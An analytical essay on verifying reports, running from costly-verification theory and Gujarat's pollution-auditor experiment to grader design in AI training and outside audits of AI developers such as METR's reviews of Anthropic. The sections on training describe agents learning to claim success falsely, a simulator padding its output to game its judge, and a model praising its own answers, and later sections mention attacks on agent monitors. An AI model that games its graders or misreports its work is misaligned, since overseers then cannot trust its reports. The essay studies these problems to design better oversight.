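Suppose an investor backs a project that is equally likely to bring in 10, 70, 110 or 130. Only the entrepreneur sees the revenue, and checking it costs the investor 8. If the contract gives the investor half the revenue, she receives 40 on average. But the entrepreneur can pay less by reporting less, so she has to check every report below 130. She checks three times out of four, at an average cost of 6.

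Now suppose he owes her a fixed payment of 50, or everything he has if the project brings in less. She still receives 40 on average, since (10 + 50 + 50 + 50) ÷ 4 = 40. But an entrepreneur who took in 130 has no reason to report 70, because he owes 50 either way. He can gain only by falsely claiming that he can't pay, so she checks only when he makes that claim, which happens one time in four, at an average cost of 2. This is an ordinary loan, in which the lender examines the borrower's accounts only if he fails to repay.

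In this simple version, the investor either always checks a given report or never does. Townsend noted that checking at random can cost even less, for the same reason that inspections chosen by die roll can replace constant inspection.

In general, the claims to check are those that would benefit the builder if they were false. For a borrower that is "I can't pay", and for a coding agent it is usually "I've finished". In Zeng and colleagues' study of coding agents, about 59% of steps ended with a clean report, so a customer who tested only those steps would run about two-fifths fewer tests. But about 23% of the untested steps would have passed, and if she sent those back, she would pay for repairs they didn't need.

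### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The checker's incentives matter too. The Indian state of Gujarat required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit, with measurements from three visits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The state could ban auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Despite these rules, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

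Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The experiment ran for two years and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
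- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges never audited these plants themselves, so they weren't competing for the work.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

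To measure false reporting under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges check some of those plants near the end of the second year. The auditors didn't know these checks were coming. For particles in chimney smoke, the auditors had reported 73% of readings at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

The table covers all the air and water pollutants that Duflo and colleagues compared. Its percentages come from adding up their estimates.

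| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Likelihood ratio of a report that a reading is within the limit | At most 1.5 | At most 7 |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors reported about 65% of illegal readings as legal (28.8 ÷ 44.3), even if they never reported a legal reading as illegal. Their reports were therefore about as unreliable as a coding agent's claim to have finished.

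Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time. The share of readings these same firms reported as within the limit was about 18 percentage points lower at plants under the new system, a gap that differences in character between firms can't explain.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely threatened to close plants slightly over the limit but often threatened those at more than ten times the limit, which fits this pattern. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. The size of the average reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11 standard deviations.

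Duflo and colleagues introduced these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The higher fee alone may have let some auditors take measurements they had been skipping. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy-based pay began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing.

The parts seem to depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with the repeat measurements. If nobody repeated the measurements, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Over time, the colleges might also start colluding with the auditors.

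Duflo and colleagues estimate the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. Their experiment is strong evidence that changing who hires, pays and checks an auditor can make reports more honest, at least in this setting. A similar question is who should pay the auditors of AI developers.

### How proof helps honest builders

Verification can benefit honest builders, even though they would have done good work without it. A customer who can't tell good work from bad will pay every builder for average work, so an honest builder whose work is better than average gains from being able to prove its quality.

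Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that when builders can prove their quality for free, customers can infer from a builder's silence that his work is poor. Suppose quality is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Each builder knows his own quality, and the customer pays what she expects the work to be worth. If nobody offers proof, she pays 50, so every builder above 50 does better by proving his quality. The remaining silent builders average 25, so everyone above 25 offers proof too. This continues until only builders with worthless work have no reason to prove their quality. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

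Unravelling requires evidence that a builder can't fake, such as a certificate or a result on a held-out test. Unverifiable claims can't produce it, because a builder with poor work can also claim to be excellent.

Fewer builders offer proof when it is expensive. If proof costs 10, builders whose work is worth less than 20 stay silent. The customer pays silent builders 10, and a builder whose work is worth 20 would also have 10 left after paying for proof, so he gains nothing by offering it. If proof costs 50 or more, nobody offers it.

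Silence is also less revealing when some builders have no evidence to offer. Suppose half of them can't prove their quality. The customer can't tell these builders from those who are withholding evidence, so she pays every silent builder the same amount, about 41. Builders who can prove their quality therefore stay silent if it is below that. As a result, she underpays good builders who lack proof and overpays bad builders who could have provided it.

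Something similar may have happened in Gujarat, where roughly 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year. These plants usually claim that the rule doesn't apply to them, and some are right, so the regulator couldn't treat a missing audit as an admission. Duflo and colleagues found signs that the dirtiest plants under the old system were especially likely not to submit one.

Unravelling also fails if customers don't ask why a builder is silent, or if the builder can choose which evidence to show. A builder who runs ten tests and publishes only the best result reports something true, but the customer may learn little about his work. Asking every builder for the same evidence makes it easier to notice when some is missing.

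### Training that rewards claims of success

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a grader (often another language model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Yang and colleagues warn that if the grader accepts claims of success without checking them, it rewards agents for reporting success, whether or not they did the work.

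If a grader awards a point for every reported success, an agent that succeeds on 35% of its tasks averages 0.35 points per task by reporting honestly and 1 point by always claiming success. Training will then favour always claiming success, even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an example involving an AI model that simulates computer environments. The model predicts what the computer would return after an agent's action, such as a command typed into a terminal. Another language model judged these predictions on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality.

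During training, the simulator began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. These additions raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate.

The judge gave credit for words that sounded like success, which is the same mistake as accepting an agent's false claim to have finished. The cases differ somewhat because the simulator was predicting a computer's output, not reporting on its own work. An agent that practised in such a simulator might also learn the wrong lesson, because the simulated output would show failed actions as successful.

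The Qwen Team made three changes:

- For some of the data, a program checked whether the prediction was correct, whatever the judge thought of it.
- The judge's instructions separated output with only one right answer from output that can vary. The judge then scored the first kind by exact match, so added praise earned nothing there.
- The training system removed the simulator's reasoning before the judge saw the prediction, so praise in the reasoning couldn't affect the score.

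*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that these solutions were effective. However, the program's verdict made up only a tenth of the score, and the judge's opinion made up the rest. If these weights apply to each prediction that the program checks, a prediction that fails the check loses 2.5 points out of 25. Praise that raised the judge's score by more than about 2.8 points would more than offset that loss.

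Other graders are harder to fool. Yang and colleagues cite tests in which persuasive text with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4, although more elaborate attacks did better. They also cite an AI assistant trained with a method called SALMON, which learned to add remarks calling its answers helpful or perfect. Its developers then added a rule against judging its own performance.

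Developers can also penalise false claims directly. It is easier to commit to checks and penalties in training than in most inspections, because the developer sets the checking rate and the penalty in advance. If an accepted false claim earns 1 point and a detected one loses 9, checking slightly more than 10% of claims makes false claims lose points on average. But if the check can't detect a certain kind of false claim, the agent still earns points for those claims and may learn to make more of them.

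### Rewarding honest reports separately

Another approach is to score the report separately from the work. After finishing a task, the agent describes what it did and what may be wrong. A grader scores this report only for accuracy. Admitting a problem doesn't reduce the reward for the task, so an agent that has failed gains nothing by hiding the failure.

For example, the agent could state the probability that its work will pass a hidden test. The grader awards 1 point minus the square of the error, a rule that statisticians have long used to score weather forecasts. If the true chance is 35%, the agent gets its highest average score, 0.77 points, by saying 35%. Saying 100% would get it only 0.35 points on average.

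When an agent is rewarded both for doing a task and for the accuracy of its report, training has to keep the two rewards separate. If training added them together, the agent could earn a perfect score for its report by failing on purpose and predicting failure. The accuracy reward should therefore affect only how the agent writes reports, and the task reward only how it does the work.

Reports could be much more useful if agents admitted to shortcuts. An agent may know about one that no test covers. If it said so, the customer would know where to look and could spend more of her budget checking doubtful work.

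The developer still needs outside checks on the accuracy of each report during training, because a grader that can't detect a false report may reward it. An agent that learns to be honest about short tasks with clear tests may be less honest about long tasks that nobody can grade.

Honesty also can't correct mistakes that the agent doesn't know about, which were common in the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied.

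By Zeng and colleagues' figures, reports would have to become much more accurate to replace testing. Suppose training halved the share of failed steps that get a clean report, from 52% to 26%, and left the share for passed steps at 73%. If 35% of all steps pass, a step with a clean report would then have about a 60% chance of having passed, up from 43%. For that chance to reach 95%, agents could give clean reports on only about 2% of failed steps.

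A customer could learn that an agent had reached this level only by testing its work. Even if she found no clean reports on failed steps, she would need to check about 150 randomly chosen failed steps to be 95% confident that the rate of such reports was below 2%.

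## Can AI developers' claims about their own models be verified?

A customer can test an AI agent's code on her own computer, but not most of the developer's claims about the agent. She can't see how hard the developer tried to make the model misbehave, how well it protects the model from theft, or which unreleased models it uses internally.

Developers describe their own safety work in several kinds of document. A *safety framework* sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when a model acquires them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. A *system card* accompanies a new model and describes the company's tests of the model's abilities and behaviour. A *risk report* gives the company's argument for how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, given its safeguards. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy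 v3*, under the third version of the policy Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and will "work towards a practice of" public review by outsiders.

The framework serves as a specification, while system cards and risk reports are self-reports. The company writes all of them, so it can change the specification. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons once applied to any AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. The new wording covers only an AI that can stand in for rare human experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its models may give attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold, though the same finding could well have met the old one. The new wording may still be better, since many useful tools help significantly.

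### What can an outsider test alone?

Anyone with an account can test a released model. Whether that verifies a claim depends on what the developer has claimed.

| Developer's claim | What an outsider can do without the company's help |
|---|---|
| A released model gets a certain score on a public benchmark | Run the benchmark again, if the company has published its settings |
| A released model refuses to help make weapons | Try to get help; one success disproves the claim, but failures don't prove it |
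| A released model is unable to help make weapons | Very little, because the safeguards hide what the model could do without them |
| The safeguards run on all traffic | Almost nothing |
| No unreleased model is dangerous | Almost nothing |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that even for a benchmark score, public documents rarely give the exact test conditions or show whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

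Outsiders can also misjudge AI progress because they can't see unreleased models. In 2026, people disagreed about whether progress was accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. That argument failed once Anthropic's internal models were included, and only Anthropic could supply their scores.

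### How much access do evaluators get?

Developers often let outside evaluators test a model before its release, but the terms vary widely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a company can give or withhold: access to the model, information about it, and time.

Researchers have combined model access and information into three levels, which they think match the meanings of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code asks developers to provide such access but doesn't say what it involves.

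| Level | What evaluators get | When it might be enough | Term in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | They can question the model and read its answers, with minimal information about how it works | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | They also see some of the model's internal numbers, with substantial information | A significant jump in ability | "The state of the art" |
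| AL3 | They can inspect all of the model's internal workings and retrain it, with comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results | "More innovative" |

If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who sees only its answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator with AL2 access may be able to see the probability the model assigns to each possible word, and so detect the dangerous answer in a single attempt. At AL3, the evaluator could also retrain the model to stop refusing, which shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

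Evaluators need time to design tests, fix them and run them again. Some get more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute got less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

An evaluator with AL3 access could measure a model's abilities very accurately and still lack information about the company as a whole, such as whether its safeguards are switched on, who inside the company can access the model, or what happens when an employee raises a concern.

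### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose audits of whole companies, in which outside experts see confidential information and publish their conclusions. The audits would cover misuse of AI, unintended AI behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would check the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry standards.

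Audits range from a quick look at one product to an investigation that assumes the company may be lying. Brundage and colleagues define four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to make the difference clear to readers. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company tells her and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, she takes less for granted and examines more of the company.

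Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, the best of current practice, as a minimum for developers of the most capable models. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the few developers closest to the state of the art. AAL-2 requires more access to confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company.

At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and they call for research and trial audits to make them feasible.

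AAL-4 is hard because an auditor can't rule out deception just by comparing the records she receives with each other. She also has to know that she has received all of them. IAEA inspectors had the same problem with Iraq's undeclared enrichment programme. A developer could show the auditor one version of a model and serve customers another, or train a model on computers it hasn't declared. Records of how the company uses its computing power, which Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see, would help, but the company keeps those records too.

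Even a thorough audit can go out of date quickly, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

Brundage and colleagues also worry about auditors' financial incentives. Auditors who depend on fees from the companies they audit have a reason to be lenient, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did. The proposal would require auditors to disclose all financial ties, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. People would have to wait before moving from an auditor to a developer, or the reverse. A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of US public companies, would check the auditors and could take away their accreditation. Brundage and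 colleagues say that ways of paying auditors that rely less on the audited company need urgent study, but their summary of the proposal doesn't settle on one.

Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, so they could benefit if audits became common. That is a reason to want the body that checks auditors to be independent of them too, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

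### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. An AI that could do research by itself might advance work on weapons, or on more powerful AI, faster than people could make the results safe. Anthropic focused on AI research, which it understands best, and treated it as an early sign of what might happen in other fields.

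Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the company could no longer use them to rule anything out. It therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so.

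METR obtained the survey questions and found serious problems with them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which meant any chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 49% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was zero.
- Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and four then said the chance was below 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted this as a "no".
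- The survey's title and introduction told employees that it would help decide whether the model had reached a dangerous level. The key table also asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR treated the follow-up as a minor issue and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But the follow-up could only reduce the number of worried employees, because the five who were worried were asked to reconsider and the other 11 were not.

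METR also doubted that employees can judge how much AI helps them. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

Anthropic had asked only whether AI could automate research completely, so a larger and better-worded survey would not have fixed the argument. METR pointed out that AI could do all the programming and run all the experiments while people only chose the direction, which could make progress far faster without complete automation.

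In May, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support it. METR relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that people had used the model for months with no credible report of it automating a dangerous field. It wrote that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information. Evidence from public use exists only for released models, so METR would have had much less reason to agree if Anthropic had not released Opus 4.6.

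Anthropic had seen METR's list of disagreements in March and a draft of the review in April. METR expected Anthropic to correct two errors, the miscounted employee and the missing word "modest" in the description of the software improvements. METR published two reviews, one of the original report and one that assumed these corrections, and recommended reading the first. The corrections didn't affect METR's main objections.

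Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review, though it redacted nothing. It could also veto the whole review. METR disclosed this right and hoped to remove it from future agreements. A veto weakens even a favourable review, because readers have to wonder whether they would have seen an unfavourable one. Anthropic allowed METR to publish serious criticism, which is some evidence that it would not have used the veto to hide bad news.

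### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic said AI had greatly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR read the private version and calculated from one of its leading indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast.

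The public sentence was consistent with a figure of 1.97, which is less than 2, but it was misleading because most readers would picture something well short of double. The agent's report that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" was misleading in the same way. METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers could not have discovered this from the public version alone.

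On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the models seemed to have already crossed it.

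The other document was METR's own study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR staff spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a broad index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Because 2 is near the middle of this interval, METR could not determine whether the rate of progress had doubled, even with unusually good access.

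METR also estimated that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number, as Rodriguez reports. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

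A reader of the November study has to trust METR rather than Anthropic for its conclusion. She has reasons to prefer this, because METR is funded by donations and has criticised Anthropic before. But METR can't do another study of this kind unless Anthropic invites it back, which is a reason for caution.

METR also had to rely mostly on data that Anthropic collected and chose to share. Some of it was no better than the February survey. In informal polls and interviews, employees said that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. This doesn't contradict the figure of 1.9, because employees can finish their own tasks much faster without speeding up the whole company by the same amount. But the employees' estimates alone would have given a very different impression of how fast Anthropic was moving.

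### Eleven months without a filter

METR's reviews tested how well Anthropic reasoned from its evidence. They could not have helped with a danger that nobody at Anthropic had noticed.

Anthropic runs *classifiers*, programs that scan conversations and block any that could help someone build a biological weapon. In its August report, the company disclosed that between May 2025 and April 2026 the classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's review of the report.

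The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the record of suspicious conversations that would have shown something was wrong. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but often too loosely to keep out even the less sophisticated attackers the classifiers are meant to stop. Anthropic wrote that a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

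To find out whether anyone had taken advantage, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything that people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Contractors paid to try to get dangerous answers (*red-teaming*) | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
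| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is reassuring about the 62 transcripts but much less so about the 378. A red-teaming job would have been an ideal cover for an attacker, because the job was to ask for dangerous information. If 10% of those transcripts had come from people with bad intentions, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 4% of the time. A reader who saw one might also have mistaken it for honest work. The result also depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag, which Anthropic could estimate by planting some.

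Self-disclosure had some value in this case. No outsider had reported the gap, and the missing records made it hard to find even for people inside the company. Anthropic had a reason to keep quiet, which makes its admission more believable than a claim of success. It also corrected its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" and said it hoped other developers would look for the same fault.

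But in February, while the classifiers were off, Anthropic had published a risk report that rated this danger as very low. As far as anyone knows, the company did not intend to mislead. The report was wrong because staff had not considered that a risk could arise on the feedback platforms. Anthropic now thinks other undiscovered faults of this kind are more likely than it had believed.

Evaluators could have found the gap by using a contractor's account to send requests that the classifiers should have blocked. Developers have begun to allow somewhat similar tests. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic, and in October employees of METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both attempts found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Such tests give stronger evidence than a review of the company's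 argument, because the safeguard has to work while someone is trying to defeat it.

The Next Web notes that no other developer has published a comparable account of its own failures. The others may have no such failures, may not have looked for them, or may have found them and kept quiet, and an outsider can't tell which. If Anthropic loses customers for disclosing its failures while companies that stay quiet don't, fewer companies will look for their own.

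The August report also included a review by an AI model. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to its internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a section of the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. It noted that a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models, then called the section largely faithful. It also criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that it described as among the most informative about whether the company's models behave as intended. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair, but left the redaction in place.

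An AI reviewer can read far more internal messages than METR's staff could, and criticism that the company would rather not hear deserves some weight. The reviewer's praise is much weaker evidence, because the company built the reviewer and decided what it could see and whether to publish what it wrote. The reviewer may also share blind spots with the models it was judging.

### Why do developers keep evidence secret?

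Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions in November made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would also give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the danger METR was warning about.

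This argument is serious because a description of what makes AI research faster also shows others how to speed it up. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which would want to keep the same details from competitors even if publishing them were harmless. A reader can't tell how much each reason contributed to a particular redaction.

Someone who has seen the passages removed from a report can better judge whether the redactions are appropriate. Anthropic (2025) gave METR and an internal team the full text of its pilot report on sabotage risk and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for audits, with a summary for the public and the full results for the company's board and sometimes a regulator. The public still has to trust someone, but it is harder to mislead several readers with different interests than to mislead one.

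Access can also create security risks. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who sees a model's internal numbers may be able to work out its size and design. An evaluator with a version that lacks safeguards could misuse it, or lose it to someone who would. Evaluators who work with several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

Some of this has already happened on a small scale. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and they later probed METR's systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. In April, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had used a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which ran without its biological classifiers for about two weeks while the contractors had access. In August, after its models had broken into real organisations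 during evaluations on other companies' systems, Anthropic asked every outside tester of models with weakened cyber safeguards to commit to a list of precautions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

These incidents are a better argument for strict rules for evaluators than for keeping them out. The contractors had access because Anthropic needed their labour, and it supervised about 50,000 of them more loosely than an auditor would expect. An audit needs only a few people, who can work on the company's premises and computers, under a confidentiality agreement and with a log of every file they open. Charnock and colleagues point out that banks, drug makers and other industries already use such measures.

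They also discuss the staff time that evaluations require, which they think companies can probably limit. Staff have to prepare the documents, answer questions and supervise the visitors, and the people who know enough to do this are usually busy. Long evaluations can also delay a release. Standard terms would save developers from negotiating each visit from scratch, though the work would still burden a developer with a small safety team.

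### Who chooses the checker?

Madison was concerned with who appoints and pays judges. When someone checks an AI developer's claims, it also matters what they may see and who decides what they can publish.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | What the checker may see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of May 2026 | Anthropic, with METR's consent | The risk report, some internal documents and answers to questions | Anthropic could redact or veto |
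| METR's study of November 2026 | Anthropic, with METR's consent | Internal test scores, the private risk report and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact, and METR could say that it had |
| Evaluation under the EU's AI Act | The European Commission | The model, including its source code | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |

The European rules give the developer the least control. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the company's documents don't establish that it complies with the law, or if the Office needs to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse access. These evaluations aren't routine, however, so most models may never undergo one.

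The EU's code of practice applies more routinely, but signing it is voluntary, and signatories choose their own evaluators. Its requirement of "appropriate" access also leaves a lot to negotiation. Charnock and colleagues interpret the lowest standard as one a company could meet by letting an evaluator query the model and disclosing almost nothing else.

The United States has relied more on promises. In September 2026, six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord has no legal force, so a company can weaken its auditor's role or drop the auditor without breaking the law.

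Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to look after its public mission, can now demand an external audit of the company's risk reports. It had not done so when the August report came out, according to The Next Web. An audit demanded by the trust would be a stronger check than one invited by management, because management could not quietly skip it in a bad year.

Anthropic has also promised to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company. An evaluator who is there every day could notice things that METR's reviews miss because nobody thought to put them in a report. McCandlish described METR's November study as separate from this plan but a good illustration of why evaluators are useful. In his statement, he did not explain who will choose the embedded evaluators, which systems they can inspect, or whether they can publish a finding that Anthropic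 would prefer to redact.

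## When does designing for distrust do harm?

A company that admits outside evaluators gives up staff time and some secrecy. A less visible harm is that people who notice a system treating them as possible cheats may behave worse, and if enough of them do, the check causes some of the cheating it was meant to catch.

### Can control make people less honest?

The economist Bruno Frey raised this objection to Hume's maxim about knaves in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997). He argued that laws built on distrust can destroy citizens' good will towards the state. Economists call this *crowding out*, because an outside control pushes out a motive that people already had. Frey thought a constitution still had to deter exploitation, but also had to convey basic trust in citizens and politicians.

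Part of his evidence came from Switzerland, where people evaded less tax in cantons that gave citizens more power to vote directly on policy. But cantons differ in many other ways that could also explain this. In the Danish tax experiment, the threat of an audit made people report more income, so deterrence outweighed any resentment, at least in the first year.

The usual defence of strict rules is that averages are a bad guide when one dishonest person can do enormous damage. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) acknowledge this argument but reply that it ignores how the rules affect everybody else. Suppose one treasurer in 100 would steal $1 million, and strict controls stop her. If the other 99 resent the controls and each do $5,000 less work, the loss is $495,000 and the controls are still worth having. If they each do $15,000 less, the loss is $1,485,000, which is more than the theft the controls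 prevented.

The dispute is about the size of the effect. In *The Moral Economy* (2016), Samuel Bowles describes a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini of parents in Haifa who collected their children late from day care. Six centres introduced a small fine, and the number of late parents roughly doubled. It stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Apparently, parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, but came to see the fine as payment for the extra time.

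This is good evidence that a penalty can weaken a moral motive, but it is a weak argument against checking. The staff already knew exactly who was late, and the centres had only added a low price for lateness.

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested control more directly. In their laboratory game, one player (the worker) started with 120 points and could pass any number to the other (the employer), who received double. A purely selfish worker would pass nothing. Before the worker chose, the employer could impose a minimum or leave the choice free. Workers stated what they would pass in each case.

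| Minimum the employer could impose | Average passed with the minimum | Average passed without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 points | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 points | 25.4 | 16.7 |

Employers who required at least 5 points could expect about half as many as those who set no minimum. Only the highest minimum left employers no worse off. Most of the workers who reacted badly said they took the control as a sign of distrust. The employer's choice to impose a minimum seems to have mattered more than the minimum itself, because workers passed considerably more when the experimenters imposed a minimum of 10 than when the employer did.

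Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the low and medium versions four times with 476 people and found a weaker effect. Workers still resented control, but usually not enough to cancel its benefit to the employer. FORRT's replication database lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also ran a version with 228 people who all received the same flat fee, so the points were worth no money. In this version, the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed the benefits. People who only imagine being controlled may therefore overstate how badly they would react, which is a reason for caution about surveys in which employees say that monitoring demotivates them.

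In these games, workers give away points, but Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, gave 244 people an actual task, dragging sliders to the middle of a line. Under control, a worker who placed too few sliders earned nothing for that round. Either the employer or an algorithm decided whether to apply this rule.

Dorner and Fellner-Röhling found that workers did better when a human employer controlled them, even with a demanding target, and that an algorithm's control made no difference. They had predicted that control would reduce performance. But control later hurt the human employers in a way that a manager looking only at output would have missed. When workers got a chance to entrust some money to the same employer, those she had controlled were less likely to send any.

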